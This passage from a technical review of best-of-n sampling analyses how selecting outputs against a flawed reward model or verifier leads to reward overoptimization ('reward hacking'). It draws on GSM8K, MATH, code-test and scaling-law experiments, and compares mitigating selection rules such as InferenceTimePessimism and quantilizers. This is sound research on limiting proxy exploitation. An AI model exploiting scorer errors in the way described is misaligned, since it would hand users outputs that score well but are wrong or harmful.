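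With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms are equal at N ≈ 280, where each is about 0.17. The hidden constants make these figures only a rough guide. An operator would also need to know C and ε for the prompt, and Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know in advance where the decline begins.

Regret can provably grow with N even when coverage is good. For any ε up to 1/4 and essentially any N, there is a fixed model, a scorer and a true reward for which coverage is good but regret is at least about √(N·ε²). In the worst cases, even the best choice of N leaves regret of order ε^(2/3), whereas a better selection rule can achieve order ε. At ε = 0.01, these are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

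Best-of-n does better if the likelihood ratio of π\* to the fixed model is never large, because the loss from drawing too few samples then shrinks exponentially with N instead of in proportion to 1/N. This applies when the true reward depends only on whether an answer is right and π\* is the fixed model restricted to right answers. Every right answer then has the same ratio, 1/p, where p is the fixed model's probability of giving a right answer. For such tasks, best-of-n with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee.

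### Accuracy on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with checkable answers. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem at temperature one with several small open models. They then repeatedly drew subsets of N responses and selected the one that a reward model scored highest. Of the four reward models they used, OASST was built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other three on larger, newer models.

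With OASST as the scorer, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N increased, while the proxy reward of the selected answers kept rising. At N = 8,192, accuracy was below that of a single random response. The table shows the relative change in accuracy between one sample and best-of-8,192, so a change of −12% would lower accuracy from 50% to 44%.

| Fixed model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
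|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

The standard errors are between about 1 and 2 points, so the losses with OASST are not just noise. But the table compares only the two ends of each curve, so even where an entry is positive, the curve could have peaked at a smaller N.

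How the scorer ranks its highest-scoring answers helps explain the difference. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of right and wrong answers from Gemma-2-2B. ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so best-of-N would always select a right answer once N was large enough. A scorer with this property can misrank many lower-scoring answers and still be safe to use with a large N on that problem.

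A scorer may also be usable with one model and harmful with another. On MATH, a set of competition problems, best-of-8,192 with OASST lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 20% but left Phi-3-Mini's about the same. Operators therefore need to test a scorer on responses from the model they will use.

### How many times can the curve turn?

In the examples so far, true reward rises to a single peak and then falls. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that best-of-n allows only two shapes, so that average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. The theorem covers any family of selection methods with a strength setting, here n, under these conditions:

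- Proxy scores have no ties, so each response has its own percentile.
- Stronger selection favors higher percentiles. For best-of-n, the likelihood ratio between a larger n₂ and a smaller n₁ is (n₂/n₁)·u^(n₂−n₁), which increases with u.
- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with n also increases with u. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + log u.
- True reward is bounded and never negative.

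Khalaf and colleagues then distinguish four cases by whether true reward rises or falls with the proxy score at each end of the scale.

| Case | As n grows, true reward | At the lowest scores | At the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | rises | rises |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | rises | falls |
| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | falls | rises |
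| Immediate decline | falls throughout | falls | falls |

Reward grokking could easily happen. A scorer that gives higher scores to technical vocabulary might rank muddled jargon above a plain correct answer, and a real expert's answer above both. Best-of-n would then return more jargon at small n and find the expert's answer only at large n.

The column for the lowest scores shows what happens when n is close to zero. In practice, n is at least 1, so a curve in the "reward hacking" row may already be past its peak with a single sample.

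As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 near n = 45, and then rises toward 1, so it changes direction twice even though all four conditions hold. The published proof relies on a result about how often a fixed function changes sign, but applies it to a function that changes with n.

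A weaker version does hold. If true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile increases, then average true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. This covers the typical worry, that a scorer is informative over most of its range but misleading at the top. The result does not necessarily hold for an average over many prompts, because each prompt's curve can peak at a different n.

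If true reward can peak only once as n grows, a developer who can measure it on a test set can increase n until the reward drops and stop there. If the reward can rise again after a drop, stopping at the first drop could miss a much better n.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a controlled test in which they generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt with Pythia-1.4B and scored them with a reward model. They set true reward equal to the score except among the top-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the score rose. Under best-of-n, true reward increased and then declined as n grew. Even when this reversal applied to only the top 5% of responses, a less aggressive selection rule did about 10% better than best-of-n from around n = 50.

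They built that drop into the data, so observing it only confirms the mathematics. Their second experiment is more informative because nobody designed the scorers' errors. They trained small reward models to imitate a larger "gold" one, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Some of the resulting scorers produced the same rise and fall on 800 prompts.

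### Scorers that only pass or fail

A pass-or-fail scorer can make two kinds of mistake. It can reject an acceptable output, which costs time because the search has to continue, or pass an unacceptable one, which ends the search with a bad result. Let t be the share of acceptable outputs that it passes and f the share of unacceptable ones, its *false-positive rate*. If the fixed model produces acceptable outputs with probability p, one draw passes with probability

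s = p·t + (1−p)·f.

Take p = 0.001, t = 95% and f = 1%. In a million draws there would be about 1,000 acceptable outputs, of which 950 pass, and 999,000 unacceptable ones, of which 9,990 pass. The chance that a draw passes is therefore about 1.09%, and sampling until acceptance stops after about 91 draws on average. A perfect scorer would have needed 1,000. The search ends early because it usually finds a false positive first, and 91% of what it releases is unacceptable. (It is a coincidence that both numbers are 91.)

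A larger budget does not help. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of releasing an acceptable output within N draws:

(p·t/s) · (1 − (1−s)^N).

The factor in parentheses is the chance that at least one output passes, and p·t/s is the scorer's *precision*, the share of passing outputs that are acceptable. In the example, the chance of success is 5.8% with 100 draws, 8.7% with 1,000, and still 8.7% with a million. The same formula applies to best-of-n with this scorer if the program picks at random among the outputs that pass and releases nothing when none do.

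When a scorer gives graded scores, the chance that best-of-N returns an acceptable output approaches, as N grows, the share of the very highest-scoring outputs that are acceptable. That share may be higher or lower than the acceptable share of all outputs above a pass mark.

False positives matter less when the number of draws, N, is small. Iyengar shows that a false-positive rate of f lowers the chance of success by at most N·f compared with a scorer that makes only false negatives. If f is 1%, the loss is at most 10 percentage points with ten draws, but with 100 draws the bound reaches 100 points and no longer limits the loss.

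How much harm a given false-positive rate does depends mostly on p. The table keeps t at 95%.

| Acceptable share p | Average draws with f = 1% | Unacceptable share of releases with f = 1% | Highest f for 90% of releases to be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.1 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.6 | 9% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 52 | 51% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 91% | 0.011% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 99% | 0.0011% |

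### Code that passes incomplete tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early demonstration of this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original unit tests as the scorer and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites as a stand-in for the true reward. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

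Weaker models produced a higher share of false positives among the programs that passed. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers first. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For many of the weaker models, a program that passed was still less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could bring those models up to GPT-4o's level with this scorer.

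Stroebl and colleagues also penalized false positives. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost a set number of points, and finding nothing earned 0. Computation did not affect the score. When a false positive lost 4 points, the best limit on attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models compared, and when the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero.

Later attempts are worse because more of them are on hard tasks, where correct programs are rare. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so those searches end early. On any given task, each draw has the same chance of being a false positive.

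Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with rates they measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that a program is correct, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. From these rates:

| Attempt on which a program first passes | Searches still running that are on hard tasks | Passing programs that are wrong |
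|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | over 99% | 62% |

If the penalty for a false positive equals the reward for a correct program, a third attempt lowers the expected net reward, so the search should stop after two.

The experiment is strong evidence for an accuracy ceiling, but the ceiling's height is specific to these tests. Much of the effect came from the tasks with the poorest tests, and the models are now old. The increase with more attempts was also much steeper for Llama 3.1 70B than for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

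### Long searches as a warning sign

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported the same pattern in mathematics while studying how to select a model's own solutions as training data. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed to pass an automatic check, then had human experts judge a random sample of the passing solutions.

| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
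|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 10% | 13% |

The figures are the share of passing solutions that each judge considered wrong. The human experts judged almost half of the solutions that took five to eight attempts to be false positives. The two language models' judgments showed the same trend, but they flagged only about a quarter to a half as many solutions as the experts, so a developer who relied on them to audit the check would have greatly underestimated how many false positives it let through. Rao and colleagues are especially concerned about lucky guesses, in which a solution reaches the right final answer through faulty reasoning.

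They also prove that the false share must rise under simple assumptions. Every correct solution passes, every incorrect one passes with the same probability f, and before sampling, a problem's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the first pass comes on attempt N, the expected probability that it is false then works out to

N·f / (1 + N·f).

With f = 1%, the false share is 1% on the first attempt, 9% on the tenth, 50% on the hundredth and 91% on the thousandth. The human figures are close to the formula's values for f ≈ 15%, though three data points are a weak test. Benchmarks with many nearly impossible problems, like the ones behind the power laws in the previous section, would have a higher false share than the formula predicts.

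When p is unknown, as it usually is, a long search suggests that it is small, so an output that passed on the 500th try deserves more checking than one that passed on the first. If p is known, the number of failed attempts carries no information about whether the output that passed is good.

### What rare outputs require of a scorer

When acceptable outputs are rare, selection needs both many samples and a very low false-positive rate. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that a sampling method's shortfall depends on both coverage and the scorer's errors, and notes that most studies of best-of-n assume an accurate scorer. If 0.1% of outputs are acceptable (p = 0.001) and the scorer accepts 95% of those (t = 95%), making 90% of the released outputs acceptable requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 9,500. The search then takes about 950 draws on average, because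 it no longer stops at the first unacceptable output that looks plausible.

Showing that a scorer is this accurate also requires a large test. To establish with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1 in 9,500, a tester would have to see it reject all of about 28,000 unacceptable outputs. Those outputs should come from the same fixed model on similar prompts, because a scorer that reliably rejects crude failures may still pass the plausible ones that a strong model writes.

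The large gains from repeated sampling described in the previous section therefore depend on having a nearly perfect scorer. Iyengar reanalyzed the samples that Brown and colleagues released for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. With enough samples, 98% of the problems had at least one correct answer, but choosing the most common answer solved only about 43%.

Combining several checks would solve much of the problem if their errors were independent. At p = 0.001, requiring an output to pass two independent checks, each with t = 95% and f = 1%, would raise the acceptable share of releases from 9% to 90%. The average search would lengthen from 91 draws to about 1,000. However, language models used as judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges. A majority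 vote among judges can even lower precision, if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This condition held on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

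## Selection rules that limit the effect of scorer errors

In best-of-n, raising n widens the search over the fixed model's outputs but also makes selection rely more on the scorer's highest ratings. An operator who wants a wider search therefore has to accept more exposure to the scorer's mistakes. Some remedies use true labels to choose n, while others use separate settings for the breadth of the search and the reliance on the scorer.

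The previous section's odd-response example makes the rules easy to compare. One response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score, and the scorer ranks the rest perfectly. Best-of-n therefore gets an average true reward of 0.94 at n = 31 but only 0.37 at n = 1,000.

### Choosing n from true labels

The proxy score alone is not enough to determine the best n. An extra draw replaces the current winner only if it scores higher, so the average winning score never falls as n grows, regardless of the true reward. The scores would be the same if the odd responses were in fact the best the model can write, and in that case more draws would always help.

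In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used three fixed models and stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 GSM8K word problems. They scored the responses with a version of the OASST reward model. The average winning score kept rising with n, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

Choosing n therefore takes some true labels. Khalaf and colleagues do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune:

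1. Collect responses that have both a proxy score and a true reward, for example from a judge that is accurate but too expensive for everyday use.
2. Convert each proxy score to its percentile u.
3. Find the n at which the estimated true reward stops rising.

The labeled responses are enough to estimate the true reward of best-of-n at any n, because its density at each percentile is known. With g(u) again the average true reward at percentile u, the peak satisfies

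∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the example the solution is 31.1, which rounds to 31.

HedgeTune assumes a single peak, but the previous section gave a case with more than one turning point, so plotting the whole estimated curve is safer than solving for one point. The labeled responses also have to include examples of the failure. A sample of 100 would probably contain no odd responses, and the estimated curve would then rise throughout.

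The method of Schweisthal and colleagues needs only one true reward per prompt, such as a user's rating of the response the user saw. For each logged prompt, the program draws and scores a pool of extra responses, which need no true rewards. It uses the same pool for every n to estimate the logged response's percentile, and therefore how much more or less often best-of-n would release that response than a single draw would. A response at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.8 in the average for n = 8 but only 0.08 for n = 64.

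To reduce noise, the estimator starts from another model's predictions of the true reward and applies these weights only to the prediction errors. It remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor. In a simulation with deliberately faulty predictions, using the predictions alone gave a bias of 0.369 at n = 256, while the corrected estimate had a bias of 0.003.

The method loses precision at large n because a few top-percentile responses get nearly all the weight. At n = 256, a weighted average of 1,000 logged rewards is about as precise as an unweighted average of eight. In the simulation, the confidence interval was almost nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8.

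The n with the highest estimated gain may rank first only by chance. A more cautious rule, Safe Improvement, computes a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single draw for each candidate n. It picks the n with the highest bound, or stays at n = 1 if no bound is above zero. The bounds hold jointly for all candidates, which accounts for the search among them. With enough data, the chance of ending up worse than a single draw is at most the chosen error rate, such as 5%. On GSM8K with Qwen3.5-4B and OASST, this rule made harmful choices less often than picking the highest estimate.

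That guarantee covers only average reward on prompts like the logged ones, so it does not protect against a rare harm that never appears in the log.

### Softening the choice

*Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and then picks one at random, favoring higher scores. It releases candidate i with probability

exp(rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/β)

where rᵢ is the candidate's score. A β near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β ignores the scores. On the Australian prompt, suppose the four draws are again C, A, D and C. Best-of-4 always releases D. With β = 0.2, the soft rule releases D 57% of the time, C 42% of the time, and otherwise A.

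As n grows, the output of softened selection approaches the exponentially tilted distribution with the same β instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring answer. With β = 0.2, the rate of correct answers on the Australian prompt approaches 65%, whereas best-of-64 is correct less than 4% of the time. Softening therefore prevents the collapse on this prompt, but no other β raises the 65% limit noticeably, and ordinary best-of-n does better with a well-chosen n, reaching 72% at n = 4.

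Aminian and colleagues analyze the rule in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*. If scores span a range R, they prove that its KL divergence from the fixed model is at most

log( n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−R/β)) ).

This never exceeds R/β. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is 2 nats for any n.

They also bound the regret, here measured against always giving a truly best response:

regret ≤ √ε_β · (√C_p + √C_t) + β · log C_t + (a term that goes to zero as n grows)

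Here 1/C_t is the fixed model's probability of giving a truly best response, and 1/C_p is its probability of giving a top-scoring one. The quantity ε_β is an average of the scorer's squared errors that puts extra weight on large errors. As β approaches zero, ε_β becomes the largest squared error on any response.

A larger β can therefore shrink the first term, but it increases the second. If the best responses have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and β = 0.05, the second term is 0.35, which is large on a reward scale from 0 to 1. With a perfect scorer, this increase brings no benefit. These are upper limits, so a smaller limit suggests, but does not prove, that the rule performs better.

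The test in the same paper fits this account. It used the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on questions meant to provoke harmful answers, and treated a language model's judgments as the true reward. With a weak reward model as the scorer, quality fell at large n, and softening reduced the fall.

Soft best-of-n is equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise to the scores and picking the output with the highest total. *ExpBoN* uses exponentially distributed noise instead, which approaches the tilted distribution with fewer draws. In a three-output example with ten draws, the divergence from the tilted distribution was 0.0004 nats, compared with 0.006 for soft best-of-n. But the tilted distribution is still based on the proxy reward, and the paper warns that approaching it faster may worsen overoptimization.

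Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. On the percentile scale, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for the same average score. Because μ can be any positive number, it can be adjusted more finely than n.

But μ again controls both how many responses are drawn and how much the selection relies on the scorer. In the odd-response example, the method releases an odd response 63% of the time with an average of 1,000 draws, the same as best-of-1,000. HedgeTune can choose μ, or the β of soft best-of-n, the same way it chooses n.

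### InferenceTimePessimism

Softening can still make a rare scorer error much more common, because the likelihood ratio grows exponentially with the score. Suppose ordinary responses all score 0.5, and one response in a million is bad but scores 1. With β = 0.05, the tilted distribution makes the bad response about 22,000 times as likely, so it appears about 2% of the time.

InferenceTimePessimism, the algorithm that Huang and colleagues propose, makes it grow in a straight line instead. Its target distribution maximizes

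average score − β · χ²(q, π)

where χ²(q, π) is half the average of (q(y)/π(y) − 1)² over the fixed model's responses. Squaring makes large likelihood ratios expensive. The penalty also limits the average squared ratio, the quantity behind the error term in the previous section's regret bound.

The solution is

q(y) = π(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

with the cutoff c chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below c are never released. In the one-in-a-million case, β = 0.05 gives c = 0.45, and the bad response becomes only 11 times as likely. For scores between 0 and 1, the ratio can never exceed 1 + 1/β.

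The algorithm approximates this distribution in two stages:

1. Draw n responses, score them, and solve for the cutoff c that makes the average of max(0, (r − c)/β) over the sample equal to 1.
2. Go through a new set of n draws one at a time. Reject any that scores below c, and accept each of the others with probability (r − c)/(R − c), where R is the highest possible score. Release the first one accepted, or one further draw if none is.

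If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005, the cutoff is 0.9. The second stage accepts a response scoring 0.95 half the time and one scoring 1 every time. Accepting a response takes 20 draws on average.

Performance stops falling as n grows because β alone determines the target. More draws only make the approximation more accurate. The regret bound is

regret ≲ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

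once n is at least a constant times (R/β)·log(R/(βε)), with the coverage coefficient C and root mean squared error ε from the previous section. No term contains n. Performance can still decline if it starts out better than the bound, but it cannot drop below the level that the bound guarantees.

The best choice is β = ε/√C, which gives a regret of about √C·ε. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a smaller order. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the regret is about 0.03, whereas each of the two terms in the best-of-n bound was about 0.17 at the best n. Achieving this regret takes roughly 3,300 draws, again ignoring constants. The operator also has to estimate C and ε to set β.

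The test results support the algorithm less clearly than the theory does. With Phi-3-Mini answering GSM8K problems and OASST scoring the answers, the algorithm improved accuracy by 0.9%, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With ArmoRM, the strongest reward model, the algorithm improved accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% for best-of-n. On the exam benchmark MMLU with Gemma-RM, the gain was 14.3%, compared with 7.6% for best-of-n, but the standard errors were 5 to 6 points.

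These comparisons used the best β for the new algorithm but a fixed n of 8,192 for best-of-n, so they do not show an advantage over best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The tasks also had right and wrong answers, and best-of-n should in theory do well on such tasks.

In the experiment that varied n, the program released the best-of-n winner whenever the second stage accepted nothing. This fallback matters for safety because it removes the limit on the likelihood ratio in those cases.

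### Drawing from the top 1/M

A simpler rule limits the likelihood ratio directly. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Ved Sriraman and Adam Block propose drawing n responses, keeping the n/M (rounded up) with the highest scores, and releasing one of these at random. This is a quantilizer with the language model as the trusted distribution.

With n = 1,000 and M = 20, the program keeps the top 50 responses and releases one at random. A given kind of response can appear in any of the 1,000 draws, but each draw has at most a 1/50 chance of release, so selection can make that kind of response at most 1,000/50 = 20 times as likely. With n = 100,000, the program keeps 5,000 responses, and the limit is still 20. If a harmful response has a one-in-a-million probability, this rule can raise it to at most 20 in a million with any scorer, whereas best-of-1,000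 could raise it to almost 1,000 in a million.

With n = M = 20, the rule keeps only one response and is the same as best-of-20. Its win rate against the fixed model, judged by the scorer, is 95.2%. Raising n to 100 increases this to 97.0%, which is most of the possible gain. Raising n to 1,000 gives 97.5%, essentially the maximum for M = 20.

The next table applies each rule to the odd-response example, where each ordinary response's score equals its percentile. Every setting except best-of-1,000 limits the likelihood ratio to 20. The last three rows give the values that the rules approach as the number of draws grows.

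| Rule | Odd response released | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| Best-of-20 | 2% | 0.93 |
| Soft best-of-n, β = 0.05 | 2% | 0.93 |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.005 | 2% | 0.95 |
| Top 1/20 | 2% | 0.96 |

The top-1/M rule has a higher average score because, for a given limit M on the likelihood ratio, no distribution can beat one that makes the top 1/M of responses M times as likely. But its advantage over best-of-20 is small. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where nobody needs performance to stay good as n grows. They prove guarantees for the new rule but report no experiments.

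The rule also depends on choosing M well. On the Australian prompt, the highest-scoring answer is false and makes up 5% of the model's responses, exactly the top 1/20. With n = 1,000, the rule returns that answer more than 90% of the time when M = 20, but gives a correct answer about 80% of the time when M = 2.

### Adapting to each prompt's scores

The rules so far use the same setting for every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the rule to how each prompt's scores are distributed near the maximum. The method scales scores to between 0 and 1 and assumes that the chance of a response scoring within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). If κ = 0.1, one response in ten billion scores above 0.9. If κ = 10, about 79% do. The paper calls a large κ a "heavy tail", although that term usually refers to rare but extreme values.

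Their analysis recommends aggressive selection when high scores are rare, because gentle selection would seldom pick out the few promising responses. When high scores are common, it recommends caution, because there is less to gain and more risk of choosing an overrated response. The procedure is:

1. Draw and score n responses.
2. Estimate κ from the top √n scores, using the average logarithm of how much closer each is to the maximum than the next score below the group. (This is the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values.)
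3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a reference value such as the median κ across prompts.
4. Release one of the n responses, with probability proportional to (1 + (α−1)·r/β)^(1/(α−1)).

When α is close to 1, this weight is nearly exponential in the score, and the rule behaves like soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weight is 1 + r/β, which is linear in the score.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three fixed models and four reward models, for n up to 1,024. They also tested it on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n tended to get worse at large n, while a linear rule meant to represent InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached higher true rewards than the linear one and did not get worse at large n.

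The comparison may understate how well the original InferenceTimePessimism performs, because the linear rule, as the paper defines it, has no cutoff that excludes low scores. If scores average 0.5, the linear rule can at most double a response's probability, however small β is.

The paper reports that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 draws and describes the formula for α as a heuristic. A more serious problem is that κ describes the scores and not their errors. In the odd-response example, κ is about 1 whether the top-scoring responses are worthless or excellent, so the method would treat both cases alike. The method provides a reasonable guess about where errors are likely, but it cannot replace true labels.

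### Is best-of-n suboptimal?

Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best possible n, while Sriraman and Block conclude that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Both theorems hold because the papers use different measures of success and scorer error.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | average true reward | win rate against the fixed model |
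| Measure of scorer error | root mean squared error ε | share ε of random pairs ranked differently |
| Best-of-n with the best n | shortfall of order ε^(2/3) in the worst cases | within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee |
| Best possible guarantee | shortfall of order ε | shortfall of order Mε + E_M, for the best M |

In the last row, E_M is the part of the better policy's probability that lies above M times the fixed model's. For example, if the better policy is the fixed model restricted to the acceptable 10% of its responses, E_M is zero at M = 10. If the scorer also misranks 0.1% of pairs, the shortfall in win rate is about 1 percentage point, ignoring constants.

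In the worst cases for average reward, the true reward and the score differ greatly on rare responses. Sriraman and Block point out that such cases barely affect the win rate, because a lost comparison counts the same whether the response was slightly worse or disastrous. Their measure of scorer error also ignores the size of each error. They prove that if rewards have no upper limit, the loss in average reward can be arbitrarily large even when the scorer misranks almost no pairs.

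How the alternative rules rank also depends on the objective. On win rate, the χ² rule behind InferenceTimePessimism can be worse than the top-1/M rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best β. The χ² rule depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores, which do not affect win rate.

When rewards are either right or wrong, the two objectives agree up to a constant factor, and both papers find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. For ordinary chat quality, the only evidence is which of two answers people prefer, so win rate is a sensible objective and the case against best-of-n is weak.

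Win rate is the wrong objective for preventing rare, severe harm. Suppose one response in 1,000 does 1,000 units of damage, and the scorer gives it the same top score as the best 4.9% of responses. Picking at random among the top-scoring responses releases a damaging one 2% of the time. The true win rate against the fixed model is still about 96%, but average damage rises from 1 unit to 20. The scorer misranks only about 0.2% of pairs, so it would get an excellent result on a standard pairwise test.

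Average harm, counted separately from benefit, is the appropriate objective. But the guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism helps little here, because it assumes a small mean squared error. If the scorer misses this one kind of damage, its mean squared error is at least 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, and an operator who knew about the damage would have fixed the scorer.

The limit M on the likelihood ratio holds for any scorer. If tests show that the fixed model causes a given harm in at most one in a million responses, and the operator can tolerate one in 100,000, then M can be at most 10.

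## Best-of-n compared with fine-tuning against the same scorer

Fine-tuning against a flawed scorer has the same basic problem as best-of-n, which is that the true reward rises and then falls as the proxy reward climbs. In the main experiment that compared the two, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, but as the proxy score rose, both methods lost true reward in much the same way. The larger differences are that training can reach outputs that no practical number of draws would find, and that it can change how the model behaves on prompts that were never scored.

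### A shared scorer and two optimizers

The founding measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold reward model, standing in for human judges, had 6 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
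2. The gold model marked the better response in each pair. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.
4. They optimized the 1.2-billion-parameter model against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the results with the gold model.

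Best-of-n went up to n = 60,000. The main reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, and best-of-30,000 returned one about a pothole. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48, the tornado −0.34 and the pothole 0.55, so even it scored a wrong answer above the right one. The experiment measures how far two reward models' scores diverge as optimization against one of them increases. The gap between a reward model and what people want may be wider.

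### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write the gain in gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The starting model's average reward counts as zero. The formulas that fitted best were

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d·(α − β·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both constants differ between the two methods and can change with the proxy.

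Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height of the peak, but that is its position.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β·log d, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of β·e^(α/β − 1).

The next table uses invented constants, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.16 for reinforcement learning.

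| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence at a gain of 1.0 | 1.9 nats | 10 nats |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.3 nats | 70 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is back to zero | 25 nats | 518 nats |

With these constants, best-of-n peaks at about 1,400 draws but would need about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. The cost of sampling would stop an operator long before that. A training run has no comparable limit and can continue past its peak for as long as someone pays for more steps.

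Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the results well. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization under both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. β appears in an exponent in the formula for the reinforcement learning peak, so a small improvement in the scorer has a large effect on the peak, and a small error in estimating β puts the predicted peak in the wrong place. In the invented example, cutting β by a tenth doubles the divergence at the peak, from 70 to 140 nats, and raises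 the peak gain from 1.34 to 1.71. The same cut raises the peak gain of best-of-n only from 1.25 to 1.39.

More training data for the proxy also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy was no more prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 6-billion-parameter policy, which started out better and gained less. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

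They attribute the two constants to different kinds of scorer error. Random noise slows the rise of the gold reward, which is the winner's curse again, and this effect is reflected in α. They suspect that responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data cause the decline, and so account for most of β. A proxy might learn, for example, that longer answers are better, because that was true of every answer it saw.

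### Similar losses at similar proxy scores

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Best-of-n always draws from the original model, so its divergence grows only with log n, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model that the previous step produced. Without a penalty, the divergence from reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

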